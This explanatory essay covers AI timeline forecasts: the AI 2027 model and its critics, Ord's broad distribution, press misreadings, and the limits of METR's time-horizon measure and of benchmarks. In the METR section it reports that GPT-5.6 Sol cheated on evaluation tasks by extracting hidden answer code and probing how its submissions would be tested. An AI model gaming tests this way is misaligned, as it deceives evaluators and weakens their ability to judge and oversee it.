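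An adviser who gives a range of dates may still have to choose between policies. If one policy is better with a median of 2032 and another with a median of 2045, DiGiovanni thinks both are permissible and that inaction has no special status. A critic in the same debate argued that an honest range of probabilities would run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, which would leave her unable to choose and stuck with whatever happens by default. DiGiovanni denies that the range has to be so wide, but he also says he can't give exact rules for how precise a forecast should be. His own objection therefore applies to the ends of his range, because an adviser who says "2032 to 2045" has to explain why she didn't start at 2031.

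### Does precision make forecasts better?

There is good evidence that precise probabilities improve forecasts of world politics. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament. When they rounded the numbers to match the vaguer categories that people often use, including phrases recommended to intelligence analysts, accuracy consistently fell. The loss was larger with coarser rounding and for better forecasters.

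If the true chance of an event is 60%, rounding the forecast to 75% adds 0.15², or about 0.02, to the expected Brier score. Rounding 12% to 10% adds only 0.0004, so it takes a great many forecasts to detect the difference. Small errors can still matter when a forecast feeds into a larger calculation. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, points out that multiplying by a rounded 10% when the best estimate was 12% makes the result a sixth too low.

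Friedman and colleagues conclude that explicit probabilities are justified "even in domains as complex as world politics". But most questions in the forecasting tournament they studied resolved within months, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. The extra precision in their probabilities was informative because they had had this practice. Forecasters can't practise the same way on transformative AI, because there are no past arrivals to learn from and a 25-year forecast takes 25 years to score.

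The study also didn't test DiGiovanni's proposal, which is to report a whole range when the evidence doesn't favour any number within it. It tested rounding, which replaces one number with another single number that can be scored. The results are a strong argument against replacing "60%" with "likely", but a much weaker one against replacing "2038" with "somewhere from 2032 to 2045".

Lewis suggests a compromise in which forecasters give a precise number and say how resilient it is, meaning how far new evidence would be likely to move it. Two advisers could both give a median of 2037, but one might expect next year's evidence to move hers by a year and the other by ten. Lifland's median of about 2030 moved by three years after a single report, so it would have been useful to know how resilient it was. With both pieces of information, the client has a number to act on and some idea of how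 much she might gain by waiting.

### How much does a date depend on the model?

Some forecasters derive their dates from a quantitative model, not judgement alone. One of the models behind *AI 2027* forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will exist, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. It starts from METR's measurements of AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon here is the length of task it completes with an 80% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

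The model began in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes, which would take about 4.5 months to double. The forecasters gave 45% weight to each later doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and most of the rest to a constant doubling time. The table shows what each assumption implies, starting in April 2025. The table excludes the part of the model in which AI speeds up AI research.

| 80% time horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
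|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 | October 2026 | July 2026 |
| 256 hours (about six working weeks) | 10 | January 2029 | September 2027 |
| 16,384 hours (about eight working years) | 16 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| Infinite | – | Never | January 2029 |

The two assumptions give nearly the same date for four-hour tasks, but dates three years apart for eight-year tasks. By January 2029, AI could do six-week tasks under one assumption and tasks of any length under the other.

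A year of measurements did not show which curve was right. In early May 2026, the constant curve was at about 1.9 hours and the accelerating curve at about 2.5. That month, METR's result for the Mythos preview raised the best published measurement from 1.5 hours, below both curves, to 3.1 hours, above both.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. One complaint was about the infinite horizon. If the first doubling takes *t* months and each later one takes a fraction *d* of the time before, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

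*t* / (1 − *d*) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The starting horizon doesn't appear in this formula, so the model would give the same date for an infinite horizon even if AI could now do only tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds.

Titotal also fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. They fitted the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. By choosing different plausible interpretations of the data, titotal could predict that the superhuman coder would arrive in less than a year, in ten years or never.

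Some of what the forecasters published also did not reflect their model. They published a curve fitted to scores on the RE-Bench test, but the simulation used dates they had set by judgement. A chart they shared widely did not come from the model.

### The forecasters' answer

The forecasters accepted several of these points. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), they report that correcting the errors and weaknesses found by titotal and another critic, plus a few they found themselves, moved one version's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. Fixing one bug accounted for nine months of that shift. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. They also liked titotal's demonstration that many curves fit the data.

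They still defend shrinking doubling times, for two reasons. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which doubling at a constant rate would never produce. They also think long tasks have more in common with one another than short tasks do. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes getting better at planning and noticing mistakes, which helps with almost any long project.

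These arguments make it plausible that doubling times will eventually shrink, but they don't show that this has already begun, and the near-term dates depend on it. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial for tasks lasting weeks or months. His estimates suggested that the forecasters' curve accelerates too early, but they kept it because they hadn't found a better one that was equally simple.

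The forecasters' reply about the 15 nanoseconds is convincing. They say that if AI were that much less capable today, its horizon would also be doubling more slowly, so the whole curve should move later. But this makes the forecast depend heavily on the current doubling time. In the formula above, a first doubling of 5.5 months instead of 4.5 delays the infinite horizon by ten months. The forecasters have since changed their central value of *d* from 0.9 to 0.92, which delays it by 11 months.

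Accelerating curves can also hide disagreements. One of the two original forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about six weeks, and the other thought it would need ten years. Those requirements lead to dates more than two years apart if the doubling time stays constant, but only about eight months apart if it shrinks. In the second case, the forecasters could seem to agree on the timing while disagreeing about how capable the system had to be.

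### Is a flawed model better than none?

The forecasters say that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Their example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which is costly now and pays off over a whole career. She is assuming that AGI is far away if she ignores it because it is speculative, and that it may be close if she avoids all long commitments because the future is uncertain.

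Models can also do harm. The economist Paul Samuelson's projections that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one were probably worse than no projection, because they made a poor guess look as reliable as a calculation. Titotal makes a similar complaint about *AI 2027* and recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

The forecasters agree with that advice but point out that "extreme uncertainty" can mean many things. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, there is only a 1% chance of it arriving in the next ten. If you give even modest weight to what people at AI companies expect, the chance is much higher. *The practical value of flawed models*, another reply to titotal, argues that extreme uncertainty should itself imply a non-negligible chance of AGI within our lifetimes.

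The critique shows that the model's date shouldn't be treated as a finding, but not that a superhuman coder by 2027 was implausible. Forecasters could use such models better by running many of them, including some in which progress slows or stops, and publishing how much the results differ. This would reveal the uncertainty about the shape of the curve, which any single model leaves out.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

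In early 2026, Ord published his own distribution for when AI will arrive that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years after publication.

He gives two reasons for his uncertainty. Well-informed people from many fields have disagreed about AI timelines for years, and anyone with a narrow distribution has to believe most of them are wrong. Many of these experts also have broad distributions, which their medians don't show.

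Ord's main example was Kokotajlo. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord breaks the same forecast down by American presidential term, with 28% in the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have an almost two-thirds chance of being unprepared.

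The peak comes before the median because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* reproduces April 2025 distributions with the same pattern from two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. Both peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031, so the most likely year was about four years earlier than the median.

Ord's argument from disagreement is good but not decisive. Experts who read the same METR charts and each other's posts are not independent, so they may all err in the same direction. They also disagree partly about what counts as AGI, and a wider distribution over dates doesn't resolve that.

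A broad distribution isn't a neutral default either. Ord gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, while the expert panel's answers imply about the same chance of AGI by 2039. Both forecasts are very uncertain, yet they would justify different budgets for the next few years. DiGiovanni's objection applies to Ord as much as to Kokotajlo, because the evidence doesn't single out 2038.

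For planning, though, the exact median matters less than preparing for both early and late arrival, as Ord recommends. He wants governments to do more to prepare for early arrival. He also thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as writing a book or founding a research field. By his estimate, a five-year project has an 80% chance of being finished before transformative AI arrives, so the risk of being too late removes only about a fifth of its expected value. Other considerations, such as how neglected AI safety is today, may favour quicker work.

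### What if there are two possible worlds?

Ord's distribution has one peak and a long tail. The future might instead go one of two ways. AI could take over most AI research and transform civilisation within a few years, or it could run into an obstacle that this kind of AI can't overcome, in which case the transformation would take many decades. The median could then fall in a period when transformative AI is unlikely to arrive either way.

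Suppose a forecaster gives the fast world a 45% chance, with arrival equally likely in each year from 2027 to 2033, and the slow world a 55% chance, spread evenly from 2045 to 2099. The cumulative probability reaches 45% by the end of 2033, stays there for 11 years, and reaches 50% at the end of 2049. Her median is therefore 2049, but a government that prepared for that year would be at least 16 years late in the fast world and probably decades early in the slow one.

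Her median is also sensitive to small changes in probability. If new evidence raised the chance of the fast world from 45% to 51%, the median would move from 2049 to 2033. A newspaper might report that she had brought her forecast forward by 16 years, even though she had changed one probability by six percentage points.

This objection applies to medians but not to a distribution with two peaks. It also doesn't show that the world divides in this way. AI could speed up research moderately for a long time, and the doubling that METR reported at Anthropic is compatible with either world or with something in between. A forecaster who does expect such a split can easily say so. In this example, she would report a 45% chance that AI takes over its own development, a median of 2030 if it does, and a median of 2072 if it doesn't.

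## Does publishing a date help or harm the people who act on it?

A forecaster with a sensible probability distribution over dates can still do harm by publishing it, because many people will remember only one date. *AI 2027* is the best-documented case, since its title includes a year.

### How the press read AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote in *AI 2027* (2025) that claims about the future are often too vague, so they made theirs as concrete as they could, even though this meant describing only one of many possible futures. When the group began drafting in early 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median. His median had moved to 2028 by publication in April 2025, but shifting the whole story by a year would have taken a lot of work, as Lifland explains in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI research podcast AXRP. The group kept 2027 because the other authors still thought it was one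 of the most likely years.

The group wrote two endings, partly because a single ending might have made it look surer than it was, according to Lifland. In one, the leading companies race on and AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other, the companies slow down and things go better. But both endings follow the same story through most of 2027, so the second one conveyed uncertainty about the outcome but almost none about the date.

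At the end of 2025 the group released a new model with later dates, and in January several newspapers described this as a retreat. The Guardian began its story by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and the Irish Examiner ran the same story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Bug ran a story in Croatian titled *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027* ("He predicted that AI would destroy humanity by 2027"). He had not predicted this even in the scenario, where superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027 and people survive until 2030.

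AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists mistakes in articles about the group's forecasts. Some articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Several compared the year it had previously considered most likely with the date its new model produced when every input was set to its median, although these are different kinds of estimates. They also attributed that date to Kokotajlo, but it came from the inputs of Lifland, who expected AGI later than Kokotajlo did.

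Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and the year he considered most likely had moved only to about 2028. But a reader of these stories could easily conclude that the forecast date for superintelligence had moved from 2027 to 2034.

Journalists were only partly to blame. The group concedes that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely years prominently, and its website showed Lifland's results by default. The Independent also quoted Kokotajlo's own summary of "around 2030" with a lot of uncertainty.

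The group did something similar itself ten months later, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced the November forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* under the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. The subtitle leaves out most of the forecast's uncertainty and the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

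### Does a missed year discredit the forecaster?

In a Forethought essay, Toby Ord writes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects some of this in 2027 because so many outlets reported the AI 2027 scenario as a precise prediction.

There is good evidence that people misread the date, but much less that the authors lost credibility as a result. Marcus celebrated the "postponement", but Antena 3 reports that he has also called the scenario a work of fiction, so he probably had little confidence in the group to begin with. According to Mother Jones, some observers who had been more sceptical of such warnings had partly changed their minds by November, despite the headlines in January. The authors' credibility will face a harder test if 2027 passes uneventfully.

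If a predicted event doesn't happen by its date, a forecaster should lose more credibility the higher the probability she gave it. Suppose you trust two forecasters equally, and one gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 while the other gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the probability that you should trust the first forecaster rather than the second falls from 50% to 34%. If it does, that probability rises to 91%. The first forecaster loses some credibility if it doesn't arrive, but much less than someone who had said "it will arrive in 2027".

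Leaving out the year only partly protects a forecaster's credibility. Ord worries that if transformative AI takes until 2035, people may dismiss the whole community that warned about it, including those who never named a date. Someone who says "soon" for ten years will also lose her audience, and she will have no published forecast to show that she gave a later arrival a 70% chance.

### Can a forecast change what it predicts?

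Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that came true partly because people acted on it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. Sarma and colleagues describe how the chip industry's trade association built technology roadmaps around this trend, and how companies and governments used it to coordinate research and investment. Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the trend.

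This is good evidence that companies used Moore's law as a target, but it doesn't show how much more slowly chips would have improved without it. Moore's law was unusually easy to act on, since suppliers could use it to estimate what their customers would need in two years. Engineers can learn very little about what to build next from a median date for transformative AI.

A company's own target is a closer parallel. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI can hire people and buy computers to meet that date, and its rivals can plan to beat it.

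A more serious charge from critics is that forecasting that powerful AI will arrive soon encourages a race between companies or between the United States and China. If the first to build it gains a lasting advantage, a government that expects it in two years has more reason to hurry than one that expects it in thirty. Sarma and colleagues also argue that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development. But they don't measure the effect, and they note that the same forecasts can make regulation seem more urgent.

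Antena 3 reports that the American vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview when he discussed an AI arms race with China. He had probably heard of the scenario, but the interview doesn't show that it changed American policy.

The scenario's plot can support either side. In one ending, racing leads to disaster, which is a reason to slow down. But Lifland told AXRP that the group had tried to write an ending with a much longer slowdown and struggled to find one that seemed realistic, and a reader who learned that might decide racing was unavoidable. Recently, early dates have come with calls for restraint. Zvi reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

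The claim that published timelines speed up the race is plausible but still conjecture. An independent forecaster probably adds little to the pressure, because the competing companies make their own forecasts and publish many of them.

Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. Suppose an adviser publishes a 40% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030, and the government is alarmed enough to negotiate a slowdown. If the technology hasn't arrived by 2031, she may look wrong because the government acted on her forecast. She could instead publish two numbers, such as 40% with no slowdown and 15% with one. The government would then also see how much a slowdown might lower the chance. But nobody can score the forecast for the policy that the government doesn't choose.

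### Should you drop a five-year project?

Some campaigners complain that people who work on AI risk abandon good projects whenever the forecasts change. Wiblin (2026) recounts that early dates spread through the AI world at the start of 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but that expectations moved out even further than before in the second half of the year. The evidence on whether many people dropped projects in response is mostly anecdotal.

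Ord, for example, put too much weight on early dates. He hesitated to write *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might arrive too soon for the book to have an effect, but it did have time to make a difference. He then decided it was too late to write another, and now thinks he overestimated the strength of that argument.

A hypothetical student is choosing between two projects in early 2026. One takes five years and is worth 100 points, and the other takes one year and is worth 60. Either is worth nothing if transformative AI arrives before she finishes. Ord's distribution, with a median of 2038, gives about a 20% chance of arrival within five years, and I assume a 3% chance within the first year. A second, invented forecaster has a median of mid-2030 and gives a 10% chance within one year and 54% within five.

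| Forecast | How the student uses it | Five-year project | One-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's | Median as a deadline | 100 | 60 |
| Ord's | Full distribution | 80 | 58 |
| Second forecaster's | Median as a deadline | 0 | 60 |
| Second forecaster's | Full distribution | 46 | 54 |

If she treats the median as a deadline, the long project is worth either its full value or nothing. If she uses the full distribution, the project is clearly better under Ord's forecast and slightly worse under the other forecast.

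Suppose the second forecaster moves his median back by a year, to mid-2031, and lowers the chance of arrival within five years to 46%. A student who treats the median as a deadline would raise the value of the long project from 0 to 100 and switch to it. A student who uses the full distribution would raise it from 46 to 54, which makes the choice close to a toss-up. If she had already started either project, a change this small would rarely justify switching.

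The table also understates the value of the long project if it produces useful results along the way. If the project's value builds up evenly over the five years, and transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at any point during that time, Ord's one-in-five chance reduces the project's expected value by about 10 points instead of 20.

On Ord's forecast, the long project is the better choice if it is worth at least 21% more than the short one. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so this is a modest requirement. After allowing for other considerations, Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

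A student who believes the AI Futures Project's November forecast, which gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, would reach a different answer. If she counts such AI as transformative, a five-year project started now is worth at most 35 to 65 points, before she subtracts anything for later years. She might reasonably choose the quicker project, though the long one would still be worth something.

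### The forecasts hidden in other people's plans

Governments and students act on some view of AI timelines whether or not a forecaster gives them one. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government that waits to see how AI affects jobs before helping workers is assuming that change will come slowly. Strict safety requirements in the near future make the most sense if change comes quickly.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. Ord writes that the officials who drafted the restrictions knew these might push China into building a better chip industry of its own, but were thinking about shorter timelines. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, China will have had about six years to catch up. If it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13, and the restrictions may have backfired. Officials couldn't have avoided this bet on timing by declining to forecast.

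A ministry that signs a twenty-year plan after its adviser declines to give dates also takes a risk. Little direct evidence shows how officials interpret such refusals, but their usual response is probably to carry on with the existing plan.

The public already hears plenty of dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Ord quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote that year that AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. If independent forecasters stop giving dates, people will still hear from executives whose companies benefit from excitement about AI, and from critics who are just as sure that the executives are wrong.

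Scientists often wait for strong evidence before announcing a result, which works well when a mistaken announcement would do more harm than a delay. Forecasters of transformative AI may not be able to wait that long. Ord thinks the uncertainty about dates probably won't resolve until the events arrive, when only hurried and clumsy responses will be possible.

Acting on early dates can also do harm. Sarma and colleagues warn that hasty regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, block defensive uses of AI, and discourage research whose absence nobody will notice. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread over many people and years. A forecaster who exaggerates the chance of early arrival to get attention can therefore do damage even if nobody discovers the exaggeration.

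### Holding forecasters to account

If a forecaster publishes probabilities, other people can check them. In November, Mother Jones quoted Christiano as seeing a "reasonable chance" that in six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. He gave a date but no probability. If next May passes peacefully, nobody will be able to tell whether he was wrong, because a "reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%.

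The AI Futures Project's forecasts are unusually easy to check because its January clarification includes a history of its forecasters' AGI medians, though the project had to reconstruct some of the older ones. Kokotajlo's median was 2030 in late 2020, fell to 2027 by the end of 2022, and in January 2026 was back to the end of 2030. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and then to 2035. Kokotajlo's median moved much less than Lifland's over those five years, although the January headlines were about Kokotajlo changing his mind.

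The history shows how often the forecasters changed their minds, but not whether they were right. The group's scores so far come from intermediate predictions, such as company revenue and benchmark results. A forecaster could get much of this benefit by publishing numbers for the next year or two and withholding the arrival date. But the people who rely on her would then have to guess the date from those numbers, and she is usually better placed to do that.

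### What should each audience hear?

A minister needs probabilities for the periods she makes decisions about, such as the life of a parliament or a spending plan. Sarma and colleagues point out that she can't tell from a 20% probability alone whether any policy would change it, so she also needs to know how the probability depends on what she does. Ord fears that ministers who hear a wide range will choose the date they like best, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that a nearby volcano will erupt next year. An adviser can make that choice harder by asking which programmes would fail if transformative AI arrived by 2031, and which would fail if it took until 2050. Zvi applies the same test to 2027, judging a plan bad if it needs more time than that or if it has no fallback in case 2027 passes without transformative AI.

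A date for transformative AI does little to help a laboratory's safety team decide what to do about the next model. The team needs something like "there is a 30% chance that the model we finish in March will be able to carry out a serious cyberattack without help". When a laboratory publishes dates, it should say whether they are forecasts or goals. Altman's March 2028 date is a goal, and people who read it as a forecast may think OpenAI is more certain than it is.

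A student needs an estimate of how likely her training or project is to be useful in time, and some idea of how much that estimate is likely to change. She can usually ignore quarterly updates and check the forecast again when she has a decision to make, such as whether to start a doctorate.

A single number is the wrong way to give the public a forecast. Ord says that almost everyone would take "four years" to mean between three and five, even if the forecaster thought it might take more than 25. A sentence with two dates, such as "it could happen before 2030, but it could also take until after 2050", is harder to misread. Some people will find this unhelpfully vague, and a journalist may still quote only the first half, but the forecaster can at least keep the year out of the title. Lifland told AXRP that the name *AI 2027* had made people focus on the date more than the group expected,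 although he was glad that many of them now took early arrival seriously.

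## Which measures of AI capability and computing power can be watched?

A minister who can't get a reliable date for transformative AI might watch AI systems instead, as Saffo recommends. But a poor indicator can mislead people as badly as a poor forecast, as the recession warning of 2022 showed.

A good indicator of AI progress would have four properties. It would change early enough before the event being forecast to be useful. A given reading would mean the same thing next year as it does today. People outside the AI companies could check the indicator. And a company would find it hard to improve its reading without improving its systems. No existing measure has all four properties, and how each one falls short depends on how it is made.

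### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most widely followed measure. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying METR's chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or ending. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation.

METR begins by paying skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR checks for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the task takes a person:

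chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the human time, and *k* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve crosses 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. For an invented model with *h* = 4 hours and *k* = 1, the curve looks like this:

| Time the task takes a person | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
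| Model's chance of success | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |

This model's 80% time horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person four hours, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success varies from task to task rather than being 50% on each. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

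In the next table, the value for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the value for Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder. All other values come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
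| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

### How fast is the horizon doubling?

The paper that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024.

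The choice makes a large difference when extending the line. The last column shows when the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, assuming it was 12 hours in February 2026 and keeps doubling at a constant rate.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | Late 2027 |
| 131 days | 7-fold | Autumn 2028 |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | Early 2030 |
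| 7 months | 3.3-fold | Mid-2030 |

The 89-day estimate is probably a little too short. It rests on fewer models than the other estimates, and in March METR corrected a mistake that had raised the values of recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates have settled near four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

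The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as individual testers typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. At a four-month doubling time, that error equals almost five months of progress. The check also couldn't rule out that METR used stronger testers on the harder tasks, which would distort the trend itself.

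### The suite ran out of hard tasks

To place a model on the curve, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By early 2026 it was running short of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February 2026 progress report. The Decoder points out that the enlarged suite had 228 tasks, but only five were 16 hours or longer. METR had measured human times for just 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

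With so few long tasks, a handful of successes or failures can change the result a lot. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans almost four doublings, which is 11 months of progress at the fastest rate in the table and more than two years at the slowest. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

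The measure then failed in a different way. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its early submissions to find out how METR would test the final one. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

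| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. A government watching for a 40-hour horizon would have seen the model fall short under the usual rule and pass easily under the others. METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, basing this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. METR had to use judgement when its indicator stopped working, as the Conference Board did with its recession signal.

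METR has since built a harder suite, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results on it in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did much worse when a task called for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

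The new tasks let the suite measure some more capable models, but with a four-month doubling time, models would reach the limit of tasks ten times longer in only about 13 months.

### Does a longer horizon mean more useful work?

Critics also question what time horizons of any length mean. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers, because the tasks are contrived and METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR agrees that the tasks are contrived. A computer can score them automatically, mistakes rarely carry a penalty, and none involves working with anyone else. Real jobs are messier, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

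Time-horizon estimates also depend on who is timed doing the tasks. METR's testers are skilled but, like new employees, don't know the project. An expert who knew the code might finish up to ten times faster. Using the company data behind his critique, Naam estimates that the 80% time horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Even if the testers' unfamiliarity explains a factor of ten, the benchmark estimates are still about three and four times as long.

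Naam's figures depend on his adjustment for vague instructions and broken tools, and staff may give AI harder work as it improves. The figures are still a good reason not to read "16 hours" as two days of an experienced engineer's work.

A gap in AI's ability between kinds of work would matter less if it improved at the same rate in all of them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends in other activities, including self-driving and using a computer, though from very different starting points. This supports using the trend as a general sign of progress, but the data for many of these activities are weaker.

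Equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without making that assumption. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's values, models took 21 months to go from 4 minutes to 40, but only 11 months to go from 40 minutes to 5 hours. If Fithian is right, progress has sped up more than the chart suggests.

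The time horizon can readily be checked from outside the AI companies, since METR is independent of them and publishes its data and code. But METR can only test the models it has access to, and OpenAI reviewed METR's June post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. Gaming is a growing problem, since AI companies compete over their scores and GPT-5.6 Sol gamed the test by itself.

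### How quickly benchmarks fill up

An ordinary benchmark measures the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly, so it stops being informative as scores near 100%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI shows scores rising from 35% for Claude 2 in July 2023 to 87% for Grok 4 in July 2025. Top scores on leading benchmarks often approach the maximum within two years of the benchmark's release, according to Sarma and colleagues.

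Newer benchmarks have lasted even less time. Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch's June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which had distorted some earlier scores.

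Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The best AI score was 0.5% at its release in March 2026 and 30% in July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the test. It scored 99.9% the same day with software that used OpenAI-designed features to manage the model's memory, as the ARC Prize Foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Anyone watching this benchmark would have to specify the software as well as the score.

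These benchmarks gave very little warning. In the spring, models failed almost all of ARC-AGI-3, and six months later the best model was solving most of it.

Governments can also be misled when their own reference documents go out of date. Early in 2026, a RAND report by Sarma and colleagues included a table of indicators in five areas: novel reasoning, automation of AI research, economic effects, investment in computing, and abilities that matter for national security. Under "current status", the table described leading models as well below expert level on the benchmarks FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2. By September, models were scoring close to the maximum on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The table also described models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations in areas such as cybersecurity, and that description was out of date by September too.

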